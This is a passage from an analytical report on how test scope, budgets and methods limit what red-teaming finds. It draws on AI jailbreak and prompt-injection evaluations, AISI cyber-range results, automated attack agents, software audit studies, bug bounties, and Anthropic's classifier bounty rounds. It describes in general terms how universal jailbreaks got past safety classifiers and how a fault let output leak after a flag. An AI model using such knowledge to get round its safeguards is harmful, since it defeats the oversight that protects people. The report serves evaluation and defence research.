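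Even fuzzers adapt a little, because they keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the code. A person who discovers that role play weakens a model's safeguards can similarly find more failures than predicted.

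*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and put more effort into the search, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Developers often test defences with a fixed list of known attacks. If a defence stops 1,000 attacks from such a list, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate of similar attacks, but no limit for an attacker who studies the defence first.

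*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures that appear only when a model has far more users than testers. It measures the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is too small for the behaviour to show up in an ordinary test. It then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the highest probability among many more queries. For example, the worst of a thousand queries might produce dangerous instructions once in a million replies, while the worst of a million queries might do so once in a thousand. The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them. Attackers who learn are a problem for such forecasts.

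This improves considerably on the rule of three, since it uses information from tests in which nothing went wrong. However, the researchers varied only the number of queries, not their type, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users more than with attackers. Testers can also search for the worst queries, as an attacker would, but the result then depends on how well they search.

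### Larger budgets and better harnesses

In tests of what a model can do, the model does most of the searching, and its budget is the number of tokens it may use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two cyber ranges, or practice networks for hacking. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven.

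Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and results were still improving at 100 million. The operator needed no particular skill for this. Each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, results improved by roughly the same amount, much as Böhme and Falk found. Newer models also got further with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial system, even the newest of these models averaged fewer than two steps.

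Larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain in points from the usual budget to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
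| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a single problem is worth eight points. The small gains on the software benchmarks may mean that their usual budgets are already generous. AISI separately ran ten models on hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the limit. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may miss more of what this year's can do.

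McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer. The share of tasks solved rose by 6 to 17 points from the first submission to the best result. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and nine when it did not. Someone who asks an AI a question usually can't supply that feedback, so the larger gain overstates what ordinary users would see. But a hacker generally knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so a test that allows only one attempt is a poor model of hacking.

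Testers sometimes have good reasons for a tight limit. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of tests. The limit makes models from different years comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed too often for AISI to measure how long a task they can handle. However, the limit occasionally produces a false negative. With it, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and once AISI removed it, the model also solved the sixth every time. This matters little for measuring the trend, but anyone who wants to know whether the model can do that sixth task needs the result without the limit.

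The result of a single attempt can be misleading even with a large budget. GPT-5.5 completed the company network range in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, and five attempts all fail 17% of the time. An attacker who can start again cares more about the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. OpenAI recommends reporting this figure because a low success rate can still be dangerous when attempts are cheap. For instance, at a 2% success rate and $50 an attempt, each success costs $2,500 on average.

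In one project, AISI had models look for weaknesses that would let an ordinary user access other people's data. One model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The harness affects how much a model achieves with a given number of tokens. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can keep track of it during a long task. A test without compaction would have underestimated the model. AISI spent two weeks improving its harness for another leading model and raised its success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved harness, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to succeed a quarter of the time, so at that success rate the two weeks of work had the same effect as multiplying the token budget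 by nearly eight. A five-day engagement is too short for this work, so testers would need to bring a harness they built earlier to get a similar benefit.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

Human effort matters most in tests of safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many harmful requests, in every system it has tested, but the time this took has varied widely. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against especially well.

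If each engagement had allowed three hours, the testers would have broken the first system and reported no universal jailbreak in the second. The second system was much safer, since an attacker would need about 40 times as much expert effort, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. But "no universal jailbreak found" would have meant only that the testers did not find one in three hours. The time to the first success is therefore more informative than a pass or fail.

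The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the developer and the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker gives about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others. Requests on less protected subjects took about ten minutes. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI says AISI strengthened the jailbreak by building a harness that kept it in place between turns. Testers limited to typing in a chat window might have found the same jailbreak and underestimated what it could do.

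One expert can easily complete a seven-hour search in a week of testing, but searching for that long in each of 20 subjects would take 140 hours, or more than three working weeks. Testers with less time have to skip some subjects or test them only briefly, and those subjects may have the weakest safeguards.

FAR.AI has tried to measure effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5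 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Like the rule of three, this last figure is a limit derived from a search that found nothing, and it applies only to attackers who search in the same way. FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls its figures optimistic. Experts who learned from what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some of the models.

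The average cost per jailbreak is simpler to calculate, but it can misstate how much an attacker would have to spend to find the first one. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that an average can't distinguish separate jailbreaks from slight variations on one. Suppose testers spend $1,000 and find 100 working prompts, an average of $10 each. If the prompts exploit 100 unrelated weaknesses, an attacker will probably find the first for about $10. If they are all variations on one trick, the attacker may have to spend several hundred dollars before finding any of them.

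### What automation adds

Software can make thousands of attempts in a few hours. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes instructions in plain English, chooses attacks, runs them and grades the replies. In a demonstration, the agent tested Meta's model Llama Scout against 68 goals, such as getting it to write ransomware or a biased job advertisement. It carried out 674 attacks, consisting of 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code.

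Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for the AI security vendor Dreadnode, report that 85% of the attacks succeeded. They also report 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%) and 20 partial ones. The 85% apparently includes 152 low-severity findings that they count as refusals in the same results. Even a 59.5% success rate shows that the model was easy to break. The saving in time looks real, although they did not compare the agent with human experts.

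All 7,727 trials pursued the same 68 goals, an average of 114 trials per goal. A hundred times as many trials would have raised that average to about 11,400 without testing any other goal. None of the goals concerned, for example, a chatbot that praises a child for skipping meals or an agent that refunds the wrong order, so no number of trials on these goals would have revealed those failures. In the capture-recapture example, automation would raise the share of failures that the team finds within its scope but leave the voice mode untested.

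Additional trials on the same goal also have sharply diminishing returns. Suppose each trial has a 5% chance of exposing a failure and every goal has one failure to find. With 114 trials on each of 68 goals, the agent finds 99.7% of the failures, or about 68. With 57 trials on each of 136 goals, it finds 94.6%, or about 129, which is nearly twice as many for the same total number of trials. Real goals are not equally fruitful, and an attacker who learns may need many trials on one goal. Still, *The Industrial Age of Hacking* lends the general idea some support, since it found evidence that teams looking for bugs in ordinary software did better with a breadth-first approach.

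Automation could indirectly widen the range of goals a red team tests. If three hours of computing replace weeks of writing attack code, the specialists can spend those weeks talking to users and thinking of new goals. An AI model could also suggest goals, though in this demonstration they came from datasets Dreadnode had already prepared. Dheekonda and colleagues say people should still decide what to test, and they acknowledge that no fixed collection of attacks is complete.

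Testers have to spend some of the time saved on checking results. When FAR.AI compared its automated grading with human judgement, the software had missed 21 of the 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about a quarter. On GPT-5.5 it wrongly counted two of 100 failed attacks as successes. At that 2% error rate, testers who make 30,000 tries in search of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 can expect about three real failures and 600 false alarms, and someone has to read them all to find the real ones.

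## Evidence from software security audits

Companies were paying people to break into ordinary software long before language models existed. Researchers have since examined the same programs in several ways and compared the flaws each way found, which helps to show how much the terms of a test determine its findings. Most of these programs had flaws that their programmers had made by accident, whereas most of the access experiments used models with planted flaws.

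### Scoping a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. SP 800-115, a NIST guide by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), gives practical advice on planning and running such tests and analysing the findings. According to a NIST bulletin (2008), the guide includes a template for the rules of engagement, which the parties settle before a test starts.

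The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires an approved plan that covers the systems in scope, the start and end dates, the method and realistic attack scenarios. It warns that a badly planned test could produce insufficient or inaccurate results.

Suppose a hospital hires testers for two weeks. It lets them test the website where patients see their records and the server behind it, but not the drug-dispensing machines, which a clumsy test could stop, or the payment page, which the hospital can't authorise them to attack because it belongs to another company. They can test only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when few patients are online. Each limit is reasonable, but a criminal could start with the payment page, or ring the reception desk at noon and talk someone into resetting a password. If the testers find nothing, they should report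 that the result covers only the website and its server, at night, in the versions running during those two weeks.

Some audits are scoped to check that a product has security features, without anyone trying to attack it. Under a 2009 law, American healthcare providers could earn payments for using certified electronic health records. CCHIT, one of the main certifying bodies, had 286 criteria. Of these, 46 concerned security, mostly features such as passwords and encryption. For 52 of its 112 security test scripts, the developer only had to provide supporting documents.

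Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) describes how six students attacked a commercial system that held about 21,000 patients' records. Without seeing its source code, they found six places where they could plant malicious code that would run in another user's browser. They also took over other users' sessions and uploaded a PDF that started a program on any computer that opened it. Austin concluded that CCHIT's certification scripts would not detect common coding flaws like these. The system was not certified at the time, so the attack shows that the scripts could have let these flaws through, but not that certified products had them. Austin recommended adding "misuse cases" to the scripts, such as a patient trying to edit another patient's details.

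### The same software under different methods

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner compared two ways of examining nine versions of one website. Nine professional teams had each been given 30 hours to build a version for a programming contest. Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes reading each version's source code and confirmed every suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers also ran Burp Suite, a commercial tool that attacks a website without seeing its code.

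The two methods found 91 flaws between them. The code review found 71 and the tool found 39, but only 19 were on both lists. Even that makes the usual overlap look larger than it was, because 18 of the 19 came from a single badly protected version. In seven of the nine versions, the two lists had nothing in common. (Capture-recapture would put the total number of flaws at about 146, or at 738 without that one version, so the overlap is too uneven for a useful estimate.)

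The methods also found different types of flaw. The tool missed every flaw that affected a whole site, such as insecure password storage, which a visitor can't see. It was also worse than the reviewer at finding ways around login and permission checks, but better at finding places where a site sends malicious input straight back to the browser, and SQL injection, in which text typed by a user reaches the database as a command.

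Finifter and Wagner looked at why the reviewer had missed 20 flaws that the tool found. Eight were in the frameworks (ready-made components) that the teams had built on, which the review did not cover. Another eight resembled flaws that the reviewer had found elsewhere in the same version, so the reviewer probably knew how to spot them but overlooked them. The reviewer had found nothing similar to the remaining four and may not have known how to spot them.

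By this count, scope explains 40% of the reviewer's known misses, and attention or skill explains the rest. The figure is rough because it comes from one reviewer and 20 flaws, and it can't include flaws that both methods missed. A second reading might have caught the eight overlooked flaws, but catching the eight in the frameworks would have required adding that code to the review.

Austin compared four methods on two open-source systems for health records, Tolven and OpenEMR. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a much larger system with nearly four million lines of code. In exploratory testing, people used their experience to decide how to attack the running system. In scripted testing, they worked through more than 130 tests written beforehand. The other two methods used software, one to attack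 the running system and the other to scan its source code for suspicious patterns. The table shows how many flaws each method found.

| Method | Tolven | OpenEMR | OpenMRS | Found in OpenMRS by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 0 | 12 | 185 | 157 |
| Scripted testing | 37 | 63 | 37 | 11 |
| Automated attacks | 22 | 710 | 23 | 13 |
| Code scanning | 50 | 1,321 | 823 | 822 |

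Of the 1,033 flaws found in OpenMRS, 1,003 were found by only one of the four methods. The overlap was just as small in the two earlier systems. Of the 1,371 flaws that the scanner found, exploratory testing also found five, automated attacks five and scripted testing six. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), a later paper that added a third system, also reports little overlap.

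Scripted tests mostly found the kinds of flaws they were written to find. In Austin's comparison, 58 of the 137 tests concerned logging, meaning the record a system keeps of who did what. Of the 100 flaws these tests found in the two systems, 66 were logging failures. Elder and colleagues used 131 tests on OpenMRS, of which only five concerned logging, and three of the 37 flaws these tests found were logging failures. OpenMRS may keep better logs, but exploratory testers found nine logging failures in it, so the small number of logging tests probably explains part of the drop.

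Neither kind of software found any logging failures in OpenMRS, and the scanner missed all 66 in the earlier systems. A missing log entry may not look like a mistake in the code, so to notice it, someone has to know that a hospital needs to trace who opened a patient's file.

None of the four methods found a known flaw in an outdated component, although OWASP lists such flaws among the ten most serious risks for web applications. Elder and colleagues had left out the tools that look for them, so their absence from the results is not evidence that OpenMRS had none. Tolven also had flaws that all four methods missed. Two students who analysed it for a university class found several by combining tools with manual testing, including a way to plant malicious code in five input fields.

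The totals in the table depend on how researchers count flaws, so they are less reliable than the finding that the methods rarely found the same flaws. In OpenMRS, the automated attacks produced 787 correct alerts, which Elder and colleagues reduced to 23 separate flaws. They suspect that the earlier study counted alerts rather than separate flaws. At the same ratio, the 710 flaws that automated attacks found in OpenEMR would be about 21.

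How flaws are counted also affects the measured overlap. The scanner found 984 SQL injection flaws in OpenEMR and the automated attacks found 214, with none in common. If both had sampled the same pool at random, finding no overlap would be unlikely unless the program had about 70,000 such flaws, or one for every four lines of code. The two methods must therefore have covered different parts of the program or counted different things. OpenEMR ran all its database queries through one custom routine that didn't check input properly, so a programmer working from either list could have ended up making the same repair.

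Exploratory testing found fewer flaws than the scanner but more of the severe ones. Elder and colleagues classed 165 of its 185 flaws as more severe, compared with 142 of the scanner's 823. Exploratory testing also found the most flaws per hour in OpenMRS, where 62 students did the testing, although it had found nothing in Tolven after 15 hours with a single tester. A contract that specifies "exploratory testing" without specifying the testers could allow either arrangement.

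### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers who use the same method on the same code can also miss different flaws. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much reviewers' instructions matter. The researchers asked 150 developers to review the same code, and each developer received one of four sets of instructions at random. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It wrote sensitive personal data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

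| Instructions | Developers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

All four groups had the same access to the code and no time limit. Asking developers to look for security problems raised the share who found the data leak from one in 33 to nearly half. This is some of the clearest evidence that scope can cause reviewers to miss a problem, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled. One developer who received no security instructions explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Another assumed that there would be a separate security assessment.

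Adding a checklist made no statistically significant difference, even when it covered little besides the planted flaws. Many developers who missed the weak password protection said they didn't know enough to recognise it. One saw that the code used MD5 and judged it a good choice. A scope can direct someone to the right line of code, but they still need the knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

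The experiment has two limits. Of the 522 people who opened it, 357 left before the end. If those who struggled with the security task were more likely to leave, the instructions would look more effective than they were. Braz and colleagues also made sure the code had no problems apart from the planted ones, so they couldn't measure whether looking for security flaws made developers worse at noticing anything else.

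The results fit reasonably well with the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, in which more specific instructions gave AI attackers no consistent advantage. Even the least specific instructions in that experiment named a harm, as the plain security instructions did here. Naming the kind of problem seems to matter a great deal, and much more than adding detail.

### Threat-led testing of banks

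Most penetration tests start from a list of systems, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires the banks and other financial firms that supervisors select to undergo tests that start from the damage an attacker could do. These firms must hold a threat-led penetration test, as this kind is called, at least every three years. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank, explains how to run one.

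The bank first identifies its critical functions, such as making payments, and the systems that support them. Threat intelligence specialists then study which criminals or governments are likely to attack the bank and how they work. They use this to write scenarios, which the red team acts out against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Most of the bank's security staff don't know a test is under way, so the test also shows whether they notice an attack. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through what happened together.

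This design avoids some of the gaps in the hospital's test. If another company runs part of the payment system, the test can include that company, because the scope follows the function rather than who owns the server. Attackers can work during the day and target staff as well as software. Twelve weeks is about 60 working days, three times the minimum described as appropriate for most model evaluations in the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

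Red-team tests of banks can leave gaps. Intelligence about current attackers steers them towards methods that someone has already used, and testers working on a live payment system have to avoid anything that might interrupt payments. Banks and their supervisors keep the results confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these tests find more than cheaper ones would.

### Applying the evidence to AI

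Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to agree on terms with their hosts beforehand, as cyber red teams do, but none of the AI papers in their comparison described such a stage. Some teams probably agreed on terms without reporting them, but readers of those papers can't tell whether an unreported failure was absent or off limits.

The case for mixing methods also seems likely to apply to AI. A developer with four weeks for testing would probably learn more by spending one week each on open-ended attacks, scripted tests, automated attacks and code review than by spending all four on any one of them.

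Code review works for only part of an AI product, though. Finifter could see from the code that a site stored passwords insecurely, but nobody can tell from a model's weights that it will praise a child for skipping meals. In the online shop from the first section, a reviewer could see from the refund code that the agent can refund any order without approval. A scope limited to the model would leave out that code, much as the 2011 review left out the frameworks.

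AI tests could also resemble CCHIT's scripts. A tester could confirm that the shop's agent has a content filter and a privacy policy without ever trying to get it to reveal another customer's address.

The reviewers of ordinary software could usually confirm a flaw by exploiting it once, but a model's failures are harder to confirm because its outputs vary. If a prompt makes a model misbehave once in 50 tries, a developer who reruns it five times will see no failure about 90% of the time, and might dismiss the report as a mistake. The rules of engagement for an AI test should therefore state how many times each side will repeat a prompt before deciding whether the failure is real.

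AI testers often lack an agreed specification of correct behaviour. The programming contest had a written specification for its website, under which two members could see each other's names and email addresses only after both had agreed to be in contact. Any earlier disclosure was a flaw, whoever found it. For a chatbot that talks to children about food, experts may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Two AI red teams can therefore see the same replies and report different flaws because they disagree about which replies are harmful. It is easier to write a specification for an agent's actions, such as a rule that it must never refund an order twice.

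Repairs to AI models are also less dependable than repairs to software. A programmer who fixes a flaw can usually point to the changed lines and keep a test that fails if anyone undoes them. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Ordinary software has a few of these as well, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in processors. A developer can train a model to resist a particular attack, but later training changes the same weights and may undo much of the repair, as a single training step often did in the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues. A successful retest therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer needs to repeat it after each round of training.

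A fix at one company may also leave other companies vulnerable. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Coordination is harder if the testers' contract doesn't let them warn other developers.

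## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's systems. The client of a penetration test pays for the testers' time, but bug bounty participants choose how long to search, and most earn nothing unless they find something. The company still controls the scope, because it decides which flaws to pay for and how much. A public red-teaming contest works similarly, but has a closing date and usually a fixed set of tasks.

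### Scope pages and price lists

0din, a bounty programme that covers several companies' models, offers from $100 for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions to $15,000 for extracting its weights. A jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards, earns $500 to $1,000. Someone who found one jailbreak a week would earn $15,000 in 15 to 30 weeks, so extracting weights would pay better only if it took less time than that and was sure to succeed. For Amazon's Nova models, 0din pays nothing for jailbreaks about copyright violations or illicit substances, so bounty hunters working for money have no reason to look for them.

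Hunters often can't be sure how large the reward will be either. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) explains that Google's published tables give only the maximum for each type of bug. Google's reviewers set the actual sum after considering how exploitable the flaw is, what limits the attack and how good the report is. A hunter who can't predict how reviewers will judge an unusual flaw may prefer to look for a familiar one.

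AI companies at first excluded model behaviour from their bug bounties. The Verge reported that OpenAI's first programme, in April 2023, offered up to $20,000 for flaws in its services but put the content of the model's replies "strictly out of scope". Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) found that no tech company had a formal process for paying researchers who discovered safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic was already rewarding some researchers by invitation.

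The companies have since added programmes for model behaviour, each with a narrow scope. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) also has a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, which pays $50,000 for defeating a fixed challenge. OpenAI selects the participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered a single product and asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions.

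Anthropic divides the work similarly. Its public bounty policy, issued in May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company tests its safeguards against weapons-related requests in separate, invitation-only bounties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced another programme, for jailbreaks that get the model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

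Even a flaw of the right type can fall outside the scope if it works too rarely. OpenAI's public programme accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from trying to reproduce flukes, but a criminal who sent 10,000 agents an email that worked one time in ten would hijack about 1,000 of them.

OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The chatbot that praises a child for skipping meals would be a difficult case because the harm builds up over weeks and the remedy might be to retrain the model, which is hard to call a discrete step.

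A report that falls outside one programme's scope may still reach someone who can use it. OpenAI's safety and security teams pass reports between their two public programmes. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety issues to a separate address, though its policy mentions no payment for them. These arrangements help once somebody has found a failure, but they give people little reason to spend a month looking for one.

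### Falling returns and new hunters

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Most programmes received a burst of valid reports in the first weeks, followed by a slow decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme received about 40% as many reports a week at 40 weeks as it had at four. Exceptions included Twitter, whose rate hardly fell, and the Russian social network VKontakte, whose rate peaked months after launch.

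The decline partly reflects the hunters' incentives. Let P be the chance that a hunter gets as far as a k-th bug in one programme, and R the total reward for getting there. Maillart and colleagues estimated the expected payoff U as

U = P × R ∝ k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

Within a single programme, later bugs paid more, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them. The expected payoff for the tenth bug was only about 35% of that for the first. For a hunter who moved between programmes, the expected payoff for the kth bug instead grew as k^0.19, or about 55% by the tenth. Hunters therefore had good reason to switch programmes, and they seem to have done so. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new programme opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

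Maillart and colleagues conclude that organisations should recruit new researchers instead of trying harder to keep the successful ones, because each researcher brings different skills and soon runs out of bugs that those skills can reveal. In their data, doubling the number of researchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data came from rewards and so apparently included only researchers who had found something, and because popular programmes may attract more researchers and have more bugs for other reasons. Each researcher's diminishing returns are better evidence for recruiting new people.

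Earlier research on bug bounties found that many organisations received fewer reports over time, and that higher rewards were associated with more reports. Raising rewards may therefore slow the decline, although it can't help much if finding the remaining bugs takes skills that none of the hunters have.

A larger crowd may not help either. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a theoretical paper, shows that even an unlimited number of participants may miss a bug if searching takes effort for all of them. Adding people can even lower the chance of finding it, perhaps because each hunter expects somebody else to claim the reward and puts in less effort. The paper suggests paying some searchers directly, or planting known bugs so that more people have a chance of a reward. Planted bugs would also make a clean result easier to interpret. If hunters found only two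 of ten planted flaws, the company would have little reason to think they had found most of the real ones.

### Anthropic's invited bounty and public demo

Anthropic twice invited people to attack the same kind of safeguard, which uses separate AI models called classifiers to monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with weapons of mass destruction. Participants found no universal jailbreak in the private bounty, which came first, but found one in the public demo in February 2025. The table combines accounts from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and a paper with the same title by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025).

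| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Safeguard | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A later version for chemical weapons |
| Task | One method for ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One method for eight questions on chemical weapons |
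| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader, available throughout |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered | From the third day, $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

This is close to a natural experiment, but too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of any one, though the number of hours is an unlikely explanation because the demo probably had fewer.

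Chance could explain the difference. Suppose every hour of testing in either programme was equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, and the demo's one success in 3,700 hours was typical. A bounty of 4,720 hours would then find none about 28% of the time.

The most obvious difference between the bounty and the demo is the safeguard. The bounty tested a prototype that refused 44% of what people asked, which would stop many attacks but which no company could sell. Anthropic had since developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the demo seems to have used that version or a similar one. The bounty's clean result therefore applied to a system that the public would never use.

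The choice of questions also affected how hard the task was. In the bounty, participants got the model to answer the hardest question in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, so a single hard one can prevent success. A shorter list, or one limited to a single kind of weapon, may make the task much easier even if the safeguard stays the same.

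The grader probably helped participants too, by quickly showing them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could learn that only by trying to follow the instructions. The demo was also easier than a real attack because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and blocked successful methods.

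Nobody passed all eight questions in the demo's first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic would have had two clean results to report, one from more than 180 invited testers and one from several hundred volunteers.

The scoring affected what the invited testers did. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading method and did not get around the classifiers. The programme paid for answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had little reason to improve them further. By this standard, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

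One report in the bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had installed the classifiers, which let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after they had flagged its answer. Anthropic did not count this as a way to defeat the classifiers, since they had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but in a live product the same fault would still give an attacker the answers.

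### Later rounds of the same bounty

Anthropic continued the bounty as it replaced the classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a May 2025 programme that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a new version of the classifiers. It started with researchers from the previous programme and accepted applications from new ones, which fits the advice of Maillart and colleagues.

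*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that bounty hunters attacked. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| How the safeguard worked | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
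| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One check on the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| A cheap check first, then a stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None reported |
| The same, with the first check reading the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None reported |

The hunters estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the first system. The one in the second system took 100 hours to find. Hunters spent a total of about 1,736 hours attacking the last system.

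The last system has the lowest rate of discovery, but the counts are too small to show that it was safer than the one before. If the two had been equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts on the last system would still have found at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time. The evidence that it was safer than the first system is stronger, but the same calculation still gives about 12%.

The rules also changed between the second and third systems. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave the hunters practice questions with the scoring criteria and found that this improved their reports. The practice material probably made attacks easier to develop. But a hunter whose attack worked on six questions now had less reason to submit it, even though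 six was enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability. Some of the apparent improvement in the safeguards could therefore be due to the new reward structure.

The third system's result is the most informative about bounties. After 569,000 attempts, the hunters had found no attack that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty, with automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks. So a bounty with high rewards and many attempts missed a failure that another group could find. The difference might come from the experts' skill, tools or time, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to separate these.

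### Contests with set tasks

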